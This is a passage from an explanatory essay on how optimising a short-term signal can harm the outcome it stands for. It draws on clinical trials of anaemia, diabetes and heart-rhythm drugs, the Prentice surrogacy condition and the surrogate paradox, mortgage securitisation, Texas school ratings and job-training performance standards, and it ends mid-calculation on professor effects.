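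Neither analysis is conclusive, because nobody assigned the doses at random. Doctors give more of the drug to patients who respond poorly, and a poor response is a sign of serious illness. Comparing clinics avoids some of this bias, since a clinic's habits depend less on how ill any one patient is. Mikhail and colleagues describe a study that did this for 269,717 US dialysis patients. Among patients with a haematocrit below 30 per cent, mortality was 6 per cent lower at the clinics that used the largest doses than at those that used the smallest. Among patients with a haematocrit between 33 and 36 per cent, it was 7 per cent higher. This could be because a high haematocrit is itself harmful, or because the drug's side effects outweigh its benefits unless the anaemia is severe.

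The direct test is to randomise the dose without adjusting it to reach a haemoglobin target. *Effects of the dose of erythropoiesis stimulating agents on cardiovascular events* (Strippoli, 2010) sets out the design of such a trial, with fixed high and low doses. The trial's result was inconclusive because the confidence interval for deaths and cardiovascular events ran from 34 per cent lower risk to 37 per cent higher.

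The evidence favours the dose as the explanation but doesn't prove it. For a doctor choosing a target, both explanations give the same curve as long as the drug is the only way to reach that target. The distinction matters most to someone looking for a better drug. V = 3S − S² can be read as a benefit of 3 for each unit of the signal, minus a harm from the treatment that grows with the square of how far it moves the signal. V then starts to fall at S = 1.5, even though the signal itself remains good for the patient.

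### Blood sugar and the ACCORD trial

A trial of blood-sugar control in type 2 diabetes produced a similar surprise. The signal was HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. People with higher HbA1c have more heart disease. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports the ACCORD trial, in which 10,251 patients at high risk of heart disease were assigned either to intensive treatment, with a target below 6 per cent, which is about normal, or to a target between 7 and 7.9 per cent. The groups reached medians of 6.4 and 7.5 per cent. After three and a half years on average, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, against 203 in the other (hazard ratio 1.22, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The investigators ended the intensive treatment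 early. Non-fatal heart attacks were less common in the intensive group, so the lower blood sugar may have brought part of the expected benefit.

Dangerously low blood sugar was much more common under intensive treatment, but it did not seem to explain the higher death rate. Bonds and colleagues found in 2010 that in both groups, patients who had suffered a severe episode were more likely to die, but among those patients the death rate was lower under intensive treatment. Other possible causes are weight gain, particular drugs or combinations of them, and the speed at which doctors lowered blood sugar, but none has clear support.

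Riddle and colleagues, also in 2010, found the same pattern as in the dialysis trial. Within the intensive group, the risk of death rose with average HbA1c, and it exceeded the risk under standard treatment only among patients whose average stayed above 7 per cent despite the treatment. This counts against the simplest extremal account, in which a near-normal level is itself deadly. It fits better with the explanation that escalating treatment harms patients who respond poorly to it, but a poor response may again be a sign of poor health.

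### What can warn of a turn

The most direct protection is a trial with at least three levels of the signal, including one beyond the level anyone plans to use. In the quadratic example, a trial comparing only S = 1 with S = 2 would find V equal to 2 in both groups. This might suggest that S makes no difference, even though V is highest at S = 1.5. TREAT's main result was nearly equal event rates under two very different policies. This could be because the best level lay between them or because the curve is flat. A third group with a target of about 11 g/dL would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

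Another approach is to raise the signal in small steps and stop when V stops improving. If S starts at 1 and rises in steps of 0.25, V gains 0.19, then gains 0.06, then loses 0.06. That loss is small, but this also makes it hard to detect. If the curve drops suddenly, the first harmful step could cause a large loss.

Small steps also take time, because V has to be measured at each level before the next step. CHOIR's investigators planned about three years of follow-up. Going from 11 to 13.5 g/dL in half-gram steps, with three years at each new level, would take 15 years, while a trial that tested all the levels at the same time would take three. A shorter wait is safe only if the harm appears early, and it may not. Online platforms have the same problem when they decide how many advertisements to show.

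Knowing how the signal produces its benefit can suggest where the benefit will stop. If anaemia causes harm by overworking the heart, treatment can help only until the heart is no longer overworked. As this account would predict, Singh and colleagues cite several studies in which full correction of anaemia reversed thickening of the heart no more than partial correction did. A doctor who reasoned this way would have expected a plateau and seen little point in the larger doses, but would still have been surprised by the extra strokes in TREAT. Mikhail and colleagues cite an analysis in which the risk of stroke depended on neither the haemoglobin level nor the dose.

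## Raising the signal by a route that bypasses the outcome

Causal Goodhart, the more likely explanation for the harm from epoetin, can occur at ordinary values of S. More accurate measurement does not prevent it, because a perfect scale would show the same drop whether a dieter had skipped a glass of water or lost a quarter of a kilo of fat.

In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging whether a surrogate is likely to mislead. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, summarise them roughly as follows:

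- Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, without going through the surrogate?
- Might the surrogate and the outcome go together because something else influences both?
- Might the treatment move the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome?

If the answer to all three is "probably not", the surrogate deserves more confidence. The answers depend on knowledge of the disease and the treatment, so experts may reasonably disagree.

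### Three ways to get the forecast wrong

Suppose the clinic's records show that each extra unit of weight lost in the trial week (S) goes with 0.8 more units of health a year later (V). Part of the reason may be that people with regular working hours find it easier to keep to a diet and also sleep better. Regular hours are then a common cause of S and V. A pill that suppresses appetite raises S without changing anyone's working hours, so it doesn't bring the benefit of better sleep. Suppose each unit of S produced by the pill adds only 0.3 to V. If the pill raises S by 2, we would predict from the records that V rises by 1.6, but it actually rises by 0.6.

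That is a shortfall, but the pill is still worth taking. A common cause can produce a reversal by itself only if raising S is harmful and the common cause has masked the harm in the records.

Now suppose the pill also keeps people awake, which costs them 1.0 of V and has no effect on the scale.

| | Change in V |
|---|---|
| Forecast from the records (0.8 × 2) | +1.6 |
| True effect through S (0.3 × 2) | +0.6 |
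| Direct harm from lost sleep | −1.0 |
| Result | −0.4 |

The forecast is too high by 2.0, half of it from the common cause and half from the direct harm. With either problem alone, the pill would still raise V by 0.6. A milder pill that raised S by only 1 and did not disturb sleep would add 0.3 to V, but a clinic that chose by early weight loss would choose the harmful one. Direct effects can also be good, and the clinic would undervalue treatments that have them, such as an exercise class that improved people's hearts but hardly changed their weight.

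The remaining structure needs neither a common cause nor a direct effect. For example, a clinic might run a demanding diet programme. Four-fifths of its patients are only slightly overweight, and the programme makes them lose 2 kilos each, which does nothing for their health. The other fifth are very heavy. Each kilo they lost would add 5 points to their health, but they find the programme too hard, give up and gain a kilo each.

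The average patient loses 1.4 kilos, and a kilo of weight loss is worth 1 point of health on average across all patients. Multiplying the two gives a forecast of +1.4. The true average is −1.0, because the slightly overweight gain nothing and the very heavy fifth lose 5 points each. The general rule is

average effect on V = (average effect on S) × (average value of S) + covariance of the two across people

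and here the covariance is −2.4. If the very heavy patients had simply stayed the same weight, V would not have changed at all. The harm arises because S fell in the people for whom it mattered.

This covariance is hard to estimate because no one can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a randomised trial does not solve this problem. Data collected on patients at the start can reveal some of the covariance. The clinic could find the mismatch by splitting its results by starting weight, but it would miss a mismatch that depended on something nobody had recorded.

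### The surrogacy condition

A clinical trial that uses a surrogate needs some assurance that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome will show up in the surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate as a measure for which a valid test of "the treatments do not differ in S" is also a valid test of "the treatments do not differ in V". To make this checkable, Prentice proposed what is now the standard surrogacy condition:

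rate of V given (history of S, treatment) = rate of V given (history of S)

The rate here is the hazard, meaning the rate at which an event such as death occurs at a given moment among those who have not yet had it. Once we know how S has developed in a patient, also knowing the patient's treatment should not improve the prediction. Prentice also required S to help predict V, and excluded cases in which a treatment changes S in several ways whose effects on average risk exactly cancel.

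Whether a signal meets the condition depends on which treatments are being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be one in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Tumour shrinkage fails the condition if one of the treatments is toxic enough to kill patients or acts on cancer elsewhere in the body.

Prentice's discussion of breast cancer screening shows how demanding this is. Researchers wanted to judge screening programmes by the number of advanced cancers, without waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without an advanced cancer have almost no risk of dying from the disease. Otherwise screening could prevent deaths that this count would not reflect. The definition also has to be narrow enough that an advanced cancer is equally deadly in screened and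 unscreened women. Broadening it to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

The appetite pill fails the condition. At the same level of S, V is 2.0 lower for people who took the pill than for people who did not. Half of this gap comes from lost sleep. The other half arises because people who reached that level of S without the pill are more likely to have regular hours. Randomising the pill does not remove this difference. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* that S is measured after treatment starts, so something else can still influence both S and V.

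Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. MacCormick and colleagues note that a statistical test can reject the claim that treatment adds nothing, but cannot prove it, and a small trial will often fail to detect a real difference. A surrogate can also pass because two errors cancel. If the pill improved sleep by 1.0 instead of harming it, this benefit would offset the effect of the common cause. People with the same S would then have the same expected V with or without the pill, and the forecast of +1.6 would be correct. If a clinic concluded from this that weight loss was a sound surrogate, its forecast would be too high for a pill that had no effect on sleep.

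### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, coined the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, yet the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several of the formal definitions then in use. Later writers often use the term more loosely, requiring only that the surrogate and the outcome correlate positively.

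The difference matters because checking that S causes V, the obvious response to "correlation is not causation", does not show whether an intervention that raises S will also raise V. In the appetite pill example, each unit of weight loss improves health by 0.3, but the pill does more good than harm only if each unit improves health by more than 0.5. To tell whether the pill helps, someone needs to know the size of both the benefit from weight loss and the pill's direct harm, not just that weight loss improves health.

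A paradox is possible even if S is the only thing that affects V. Suppose V is 0 when S is 0, 4 when S is 5, and 5 when S is 20. Everyone starts with an S of 5, and a treatment moves half of them to 20 and the other half to 0. Average S doubles from 5 to 10, while average V falls from 4 to 2.5. The surrogacy condition holds exactly, and a higher S is always better for the person who has it. The averages move in opposite directions because gaining 15 units of S raises V by only 1, while losing 5 units lowers it by 4.

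*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- In both the treated and the untreated group, people with a higher S are more likely to have a high V.
- Whatever level of S one picks, the share of people above it is at least as large in the treated group as in the untreated group.
- Among people with the same S, those who received the treatment are at least as likely to have a high V as those who did not.

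The proof has two steps. First, we give the untreated group the treated group's distribution of S, while keeping the untreated group's V at each level of S. Average V cannot fall, because more people now have a high S and people with a high S have a higher V on average. Second, we replace the untreated group's V at each level of S with the treated group's V, which is no worse. The result is the treated group, so its average V is at least as high as the untreated group's. In the example where S falls to 0 for half the people, the treatment raises average S but does not meet the requirement about every level of S. The appetite pill does not meet the requirement about people with the same S.

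A trial that records both S and V can check all three conditions, since each compares groups that investigators can observe. But people want a surrogate so that the next trial doesn't have to wait for V. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) points out that conditions confirmed in one study rule out the paradox in the next only if the relation between S and V stays exactly the same in each group, which it describes as unlikely. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so a treatment can violate one and still do good.

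Shafie Khorassani and colleagues show that the risk of a paradox depends on the size of treatments' effects on S and V, as well as on the correlation between those effects. Suppose that, across many treatments, the two effects are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1 each, and that they average 1 on S and 0.2 on V. A new treatment whose effect on S is exactly average still has a 32 per cent chance of making V worse, because its predicted effect on V is only 0.2 and a modest error in the prediction is enough to change the sign.

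### Suppressing extra heartbeats

Heart attack survivors often have premature ventricular complexes, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with such irregular rhythms are more likely to die of heart disease. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, and regulators licensed drugs of this kind for that effect. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether suppressing the beats would also prevent deaths.

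*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The trial enrolled 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. Encainide or flecainide was given to 755 of them and a placebo to the other 743. The investigators had first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so there was little doubt that the signal had improved.

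They stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months. Deaths from irregular heart rhythms were 3.6 times as frequent on the drugs as on placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9), and deaths from all causes were 2.5 times as frequent (1.6 to 4.5). Even the low ends of these intervals imply a large increase in deaths, so chance is a much less plausible explanation than in the first trials of high haemoglobin targets.

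A shared cause probably explains part of the failure. A badly damaged heart produces more extra beats and is also more likely to stop, and suppressing the beats does not repair the damage. This could explain why the drugs did not save lives, but hardly why they increased deaths. The drugs must also have done harm themselves, and Karakasis and colleagues describe a likely way. Flecainide slows the electrical impulse that travels through the heart muscle. Conduction is already slow and uneven in muscle that is short of blood. If the drug slows it further, the impulse can circle back into tissue that has recovered from the previous beat and set off a dangerous rhythm.

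The size of this harm seems to depend on the patient. About 78 per cent of the patients in CAST joined within 30 days of their heart attack, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors were wrong to extend the CAST result to nearly everyone with structural heart disease. They cite a study of people with stable coronary disease and atrial fibrillation, another rhythm disorder. Over three years, 9.1 per cent of those on flecainide died, compared with 19.3 per cent of matched patients on a different class of drug.

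Those drugs were not assigned at random, and doctors have tended to avoid giving flecainide to their sickest patients since CAST, so the comparison probably makes the drug look better than it is. Another cohort in the same review fits the proposed mechanism better. Among patients with obstructed coronary arteries, those on flecainide's class of drugs did much worse than those on sotalol, a drug from another class (hazard ratio 3.80, confidence interval 1.67 to 8.67), while deaths did not increase in selected patients without obstructions. If this is right, testing the surrogate in patients with good blood flow would have revealed few problems.

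### Raising HDL cholesterol and lowering blood sugar

People with more HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. They also tend to be slimmer, exercise more and smoke less, and these differences could explain both the higher HDL and the fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that transfers cholesterol from HDL to other particles in the blood.

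Its main trial, ILLUMINATE, randomised 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease to take atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. Barter and colleagues reported the results in 2007. In patients taking torcetrapib, HDL rose by 72 per cent over a year, and LDL cholesterol, which doctors try to lower, fell by 25 per cent. Yet 93 patients died in the torcetrapib group, against 59 in the group taking atorvastatin alone (hazard ratio 1.58, confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). Heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events also increased (hazard ratio 1.25). Pfizer ended the trial early and abandoned the drug.

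Torcetrapib had effects that did not depend on cholesterol. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg on average and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt. These effects were off-target, meaning that the drug acted on something other than CETP, the protein it was designed to block. Barter and colleagues thought they might explain the deaths but could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself. Later CETP blockers with much smaller effects on blood pressure did not increase deaths in large trials, which makes the off-target explanation more likely. Even if that explanation is right, it does not show that raising HDL is useful, which has to be judged by comparing many drugs.

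How much a one-point fall in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, benefits a patient can depend on which drug caused it. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) recounts that American and European regulators approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999 and 2000 because it lowered blood sugar and HbA1c in short trials. In RECORD, a later trial that followed 4,447 patients for about six years, adding rosiglitazone to standard drugs did not reduce cardiovascular risk, and it increased hospital admissions for heart failure.

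Ciani and colleagues also cite a broader comparison, in which trials with a surrogate as their main outcome reported treatment effects 46 per cent larger, as a ratio of odds ratios, than trials that measured outcomes such as survival (confidence interval 5 to 104 per cent). The two sets of trials tested different treatments, and even a sound surrogate may respond more strongly than the final outcome, so bypass routes may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a regulator who assumes that the effect on patients will be as large as the effect on the surrogate will usually expect too much.

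### Why stronger optimisation favours bypass routes

A simple model explains why bypass routes should become more common as people try harder, which these examples do not. Suppose honest methods can raise S by at most 3 units, and each of those units adds 1 to V. Every further unit of S has to come from a bypass route and subtracts 0.5 from V.

| S | Units from honest routes | Units from bypass routes | V |
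|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | −0.5 |

Up to S = 3 the signal predicts V perfectly, so checking it in that range would reveal no fault. The same was true of the nail factory until it ran out of waste to remove and began making smaller nails. V rises and then falls as S increases, as it does in extremal Goodhart, but a high S is not itself the problem here, because ten honest units would be worth 10. Finding new honest routes or closing the bypass routes would therefore do more good than limiting S.

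The same thing happens when an organisation selects from many options without knowing how any of them works. Suppose a company tests many changes to its product, each of which moves S partly by an honest route and partly by a bypass. The two parts are independent, normally distributed and average zero, with standard deviations h and b. For a change that raises S by one unit, the expected change in V is

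(h² − 0.5 × b²) / (h² + b²)

When the product is new, there is plenty left to improve. With h = 2 and b = 1, each unit of S brings a gain of 0.7 in V. As the company adopts the best improvements, the honest effects of those that remain become smaller. Once h has fallen to 0.5, with b still at 1, each unit of S brings a loss of 0.2 in V. The signal and the test are the same as before, but choosing changes by them now lowers V because the company has already adopted the best improvements.

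Someone who wants the highest S will turn to the bypass once the next honest unit costs more than a bypass unit, even if honest units are still available. Suppose the first honest unit costs 1, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, while a bypass unit always costs 3.5. With a budget of 13, that person will buy three honest units and two bypass units, reaching S = 5 and V = 2. If someone then discovers a bypass that costs 1.5 a unit, the same budget buys one honest unit and eight bypass units, which raises S to 9 and lowers V to −3.

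## When people rewarded for early results change what the results mean

A clinic that pays its coaches for early weight loss can change how its patients lose weight. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients used to lose two kilos in the trial week. Of these, 27 had changed what they ate and gained 10 points of health over the next year, while 3 had only lost water and gained nothing. A loss of two kilos therefore predicted an average gain of 9 points. The clinic then offers coaches a bonus for every patient who loses two kilos. Some coaches work harder on diets, and others tell patients to drink less before the weigh-in. Now 60 of every 100 patients lose two kilos, 30 by changing what they eat and 30 by losing water, so a loss of two kilos predicts an average gain of only 5 points.

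The general rule is

average V at a given S = sum over routes of (share of people at S who took that route) × (their average V)

and the bonus changed only the shares. It also did some good, since the total gain in health rose from 270 points to 300. But a clinic that forecast from its old records would have expected 540. A reward can make a signal a much worse guide and still be better than no reward.

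Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. A statistical relation partly reflects how people behaved under the rules of the time. When the rules change, people may behave differently, and a forecast based on the old relation can be badly wrong. The clinic's records were accurate, but they described patients whose coaches weren't offered a bonus.

We can blame a reward for a poor signal only if the signal was better without it. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *A General Test of Gaming*, propose comparing the correlation between a measure and the organisation's true goal before and after the organisation starts to reward the measure. They treat a fall as evidence of gaming, and found one in data from a public-sector organisation. However, range restriction can also cause a fall if the reward brings everybody's score close to the target. The comparison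 still matters in practice, because dropping the reward may restore a correlation that the reward weakened, but won't help if the measure never tracked the goal.

### Mortgages that looked the same on paper

Subprime mortgages are home loans to borrowers with weak credit records. A lender that keeps such a loan loses money if the borrower defaults. In securitisation, the lender sells the loan, and investors buy securities that pay out from a large pool of loans. The investors then bear most of the loss from a default. They could typically return a loan only if it defaulted within three months.

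Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) explain in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* how this changes what a lender bothers to find out. Some information about a borrower is hard, meaning an outsider can verify it, such as a credit score or the loan's size relative to the house's value. Other information is soft. A loan officer may learn in an interview that the borrower's job is insecure, or suspect that the appraiser has overvalued the house, but cannot prove this to an investor.

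Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty have a 5 per cent chance of default, and the other 20, whose jobs are insecure, have a 40 per cent chance. A lender that interviews everyone can turn down the 20, and 5 per cent of its loans will default. A lender that skips the interviews lends to all 100, and 12 per cent will default. A lender that keeps its loans recovers the cost of interviews through fewer defaults. A lender that sells them cannot, because investors pay the same for any two loans with the same hard information, such as a credit score. Investors who foresee the problem will pay less for all the loans, but this gives the lender no reason to resume interviews. Deferring part of the lender's pay would give it a reason to interview applicants.

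The share of subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30 per cent in 1997 to almost 85 per cent in 2006. Nobody outside the lender can observe soft information directly, so Rajan and colleagues looked for traces of it in interest rates. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3 per cent of the variation in borrowers' interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 per cent by 2006. Rates also converged among borrowers with the same credit score, about three times as fast at scores below 600, where soft information matters most, as at higher scores. If lenders had simply become more willing to take on risky borrowers, rates at a given score should have spread out.

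Rajan and colleagues then fitted a model to loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitised about 35 per cent of subprime loans on average. The model used the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and the amount of documentation to predict whether a loan would default within two years. They applied it to loans made from 2001 onwards, when the average share securitised was about 70 per cent. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 per cent defaulted, but the model had predicted only about 6.1 per cent.

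The errors grew as securitisation increased. The table gives the number of percentage points by which actual defaults exceeded the forecast.

| Loans made in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted on all earlier years | Refitted, with house prices included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Falling house prices explain part of the later errors. The last column uses a version of the model that includes the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known when the loan was made. Even with that information, about half of the error remains. House prices also cannot easily explain the errors for 2004 and earlier, because the national index did not show a two-year fall until August 2007.

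The model failed worst for borrowers with low credit scores, small deposits and little documentation of their income or assets. Among loans made in 2006, the model's error was about a third smaller for borrowers whose credit scores were 70 points higher. This is the pattern we would expect if lenders had stopped collecting soft information, because interviews had been most useful for borrowers with weak credit and little documentation.

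When Rajan and colleagues used loans from earlier years to predict defaults on poorly documented loans made in 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero. The model was never good at identifying which individual loans would fail, but it predicted the average default rate accurately until lenders changed whom they lent to. Borrowers did not need to manipulate their credit scores for the predictions to fail. A score of 600 still measured the same credit history, but it no longer implied that a loan officer had questioned the borrower and been satisfied with the answers.

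Changed incentives may not be the whole explanation. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested default models on loans made between 2004 and 2016. Forecasts deteriorated quickly when they applied a model to loans from other years, whether they used standard regression or machine learning. This also happened with loans made after 2008, when the kind of securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. They attribute the deterioration to changes in how well facts known when a loan is made predict the later events that trigger default. A failed forecast is therefore weak evidence of changed incentives by itself. The stronger evidence is that rates converged, and errors were largest, where soft information had mattered most.

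### Two pass marks in Texas

In 1993, Texas began to rate its high schools by the share of tenth-grade students, aged about 16, who passed exams in reading, writing and mathematics. A school's rating depended on its lowest pass rate in any subject for any student group, which was nearly always in mathematics. Newspapers printed the ratings, and a school rated Low-Performing faced an evaluation that could end in dismissals or closure. To avoid that rating, a school needed a pass rate of 25 per cent in 1995, and the requirement rose by five points a year to 50 per cent in 2000. A better rating, Recognized, required 70 per cent at first and 80 per cent from 1998.

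The pass rate is the short-term signal here, and the long-term value is how students fare as adults. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) followed 887,713 students who started high school between 1995 and 1999. The study used each school's intake to predict when the rising requirements would put the school at risk of a Low-Performing rating or within reach of a Recognized one, then compared year groups in the same school that faced different amounts of pressure.

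Pressure mattered most for students who had failed an exam in eighth grade, two years before the test that counted:

| Effect on students who had failed an eighth-grade exam | Pressure to avoid Low-Performing | Pressure to reach Recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics on time | +4.7 points | −0.4 points (not significant) |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
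| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

These effects are large for this group, because only about 10 per cent of them attended a four-year college and they earned an average of $14,000 at age 25. Neither kind of pressure had a significant long-run effect on students who had passed their eighth-grade exams. With a second method, which also used changes in each school's intake, the estimated loss in college attendance from the pressure to reach Recognized was larger, and the loss in earnings was similar.

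The two groups of schools seem to have sought better ratings in different ways. Students in special education could sit the exam, but their results did not count towards the rating. In schools within reach of a Recognized rating, pressure made low scorers 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter special education between eighth and tenth grade, compared with a normal rate of only about 2 per cent. These students also completed fewer mathematics courses. In schools at risk of the lowest rating, low scorers completed more mathematics courses, including some beyond the level of the exam.

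Arithmetic partly explains the difference. Suppose a school has 100 students, 78 of whom would pass, and it needs a pass rate of 80 per cent. It could remove 3 failing students from the count, since 78 out of 97 is just over 80 per cent. A school where 40 out of 100 would pass, and which needs 45 per cent, would have to remove 12. Schools at risk of the lowest rating were also nearly twice as large on average, so they would have had to reclassify a conspicuous number of students. Teaching more mathematics was probably easier, so these schools took the honest route, whereas people in the earlier model turned to a bypass when honest routes ran out.

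Deming and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting for special education status, which removed the estimated harm to low scorers. Adjusting for mathematics courses removed nearly all the estimated gains in degrees and earnings. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because schools did not assign students to special education or extra mathematics at random.

Whether pressure weakened the link between scores and earnings therefore depended on the pass mark. The link appears to have held around the lower mark, where Deming and colleagues put the overall gain in earnings at about 1 per cent, roughly what ordinary comparisons between students with higher and lower scores would predict. Around the higher mark, a school could improve its pass rate by changing whom it counted, and the students it left out were worse off later. Officials could not have distinguished the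 two kinds of improvement from the ratings alone.

The study compares more pressure with less, so it cannot show whether Texas students would have been better off with no ratings at all. The rise in the state's pass rates is a poor guide, partly because the exam became easier between 1995 and 1998. Evidence from other places is mixed. Deming and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Wong that compared earnings across states with different exposure to school accountability and found inconsistent effects. They also cite 2006 work by Donovan, Figlio and Rush, which found that systems requiring only minimum competency lowered high achievers' later college performance, while more demanding systems improved performance in college mathematics.

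### Good outcomes and good effects in job training

Texas schools could raise their pass rates by teaching more, but a measure can also reward the wrong thing before anybody tries to game it. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) seems to have had this problem. It was the main US training programme for disadvantaged workers in the 1980s and 1990s. It judged local training centres by trainees' employment and earnings when they left the programme and 13 weeks later, and gave centres that met their targets extra money for training.

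These measures record outcomes, but the programme existed to make people better off than they would have been without it. Suppose Ana would earn $400 a week without training and $410 with it, while Ben would earn $100 without it and $180 with it. Training would raise Ana's earnings by $10 and Ben's by $80, but a centre with one place left would get better results by choosing Ana, because she would earn more afterwards. Choosing people who will do well anyway is known as cream skimming. It wastes places if those people gain less from training than others would, but directs training to where it does the most good if they gain more, so a study has to measure the gains to tell which is happening.

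Programmes use outcomes because outcome data are cheap and quick to collect. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) point out in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that estimating an effect requires a comparison group, skilled analysts and usually years of waiting. They also describe how early earnings can mislead even about whether an effect is positive or negative. Good training may encourage someone to go back to college, which lowers their earnings for a year or two and then raises them.

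An experiment at 16 of the more than 600 JTPA centres made it possible to check the measures. The centres randomly assigned accepted applicants to the programme or to a control group that could not use its services for 18 months. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) divided the adult participants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education, recent employment and training centre. It then compared the trainees' average early results in each group with the programme's effect after 18 and 30 months, to check whether groups with better early results had also gained more.

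Groups with better early results mostly had not gained more in later earnings. Among women, a group whose average wage at exit was a dollar an hour higher gained $578 less in total earnings over 18 months (standard error $304) and $1,730 less over 30 months (standard error $1,281). Among men, groups with higher employment 13 weeks after exit seemed to gain more over 30 months, though this fell just short of statistical significance. Measuring results at 13 weeks instead of at exit usually made the prediction worse.

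Heckman and colleagues call some of these relationships perverse, but chance could account for most of them. They report 32 relationships, pairing each of four early measures with each of four long-run effects, for men and women separately. Only one is significant at the 5 per cent level, and it is negative. If there were no real relationships, we would still expect one or two significant results. No early measure explained more than about 12 per cent of the differences between groups in long-run effects. Some of that weakness must come from the experiment itself, because effects in small groups are hard to estimate and the errors would hide a modest relationship.

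Another analysis of the same data assumed that training doesn't change how people rank by earnings. Under that assumption, the programme did nothing for the lowest-earning fifth of women, who earned nothing with or without training, and raised most of the others' earnings by about $800 over 18 months. If this is right, cream skimming did little harm.

The experiment took place while the standards were already in force, so it cannot show directly whether they had weakened the link. Heckman and colleagues give an example of what such data can hide:

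| | Long-run effect | Early result |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, classroom training | 100 | 20 |
| Group A, help with job search | 40 | 40 |
| Group B, classroom training | 30 | 10 |
| Group B, help with job search | 40 | 40 |

Staff who care about long-run effects will send group A to the classroom and help group B look for work. If they care about early results instead, they will help both groups look for work, and each member of group A will lose 60 units of long-run benefit. A researcher who later compares the groups will find the same early results and the same long-run effects in both, and will see no sign of the loss.

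Older evidence suggests that the link was weak from the start. Heckman and colleagues describe a 1980 study by Gay and Borus of people who entered four training programmes between 1968 and 1970, more than a decade before JTPA. Employment in the quarter after the programme did not consistently predict how much participants gained from it. Measures of change, such as the increase in weeks worked since before the programme, predicted this better, as we would expect if the main fault was counting outcomes instead of effects.

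Three of the five other studies they review also found that early outcomes predict gains poorly, while two were more favourable. In the most favourable, which covered a programme that trained women on welfare as home health aides, early measures predicted gains in earnings fairly well, perhaps because the trainees were alike and all received the same training. When people would have earned similar amounts without a programme, differences in their outcomes mostly reflect differences in how much it helped them.

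The standards may still have made a weak measure worse. Training centres manipulated the dates on which trainees officially finished, and the US Department of Labor kept changing its rules on when to record whether they had jobs. Courty and Marschke's *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* found that strategic reporting of results in a large government organisation harmed the organisation's true goal. On the other hand, the standards may have made staff work harder for all trainees. If this added $100 to every trainee's gain, comparisons between groups would not reveal it, because every group would have gained the same amount.

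### Calculus teachers at the Air Force Academy

Even a correctly measured early effect may be a poor predictor of a later one. The United States Air Force Academy is a good place to test this because it assigns students to professors at random in its compulsory courses. All students in introductory calculus follow the same syllabus and sit the same exam. Each professor marks one question for every student, so a lenient professor cannot raise the marks of one class. Students must then take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering, even if they did badly in calculus.

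Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students to estimate each calculus professor's effect on students' results in introductory calculus and on the same students' results in later courses. On either measure, a professor one standard deviation above average raised students' results by about 0.05 standard deviations, which in calculus is about 0.6 per cent of the total marks.

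To find how much of the early effect lasts, Carrell and West divided the covariance of the two effects by the variance of the first:

persistence = −0.0004 / 0.0028 = −0.14

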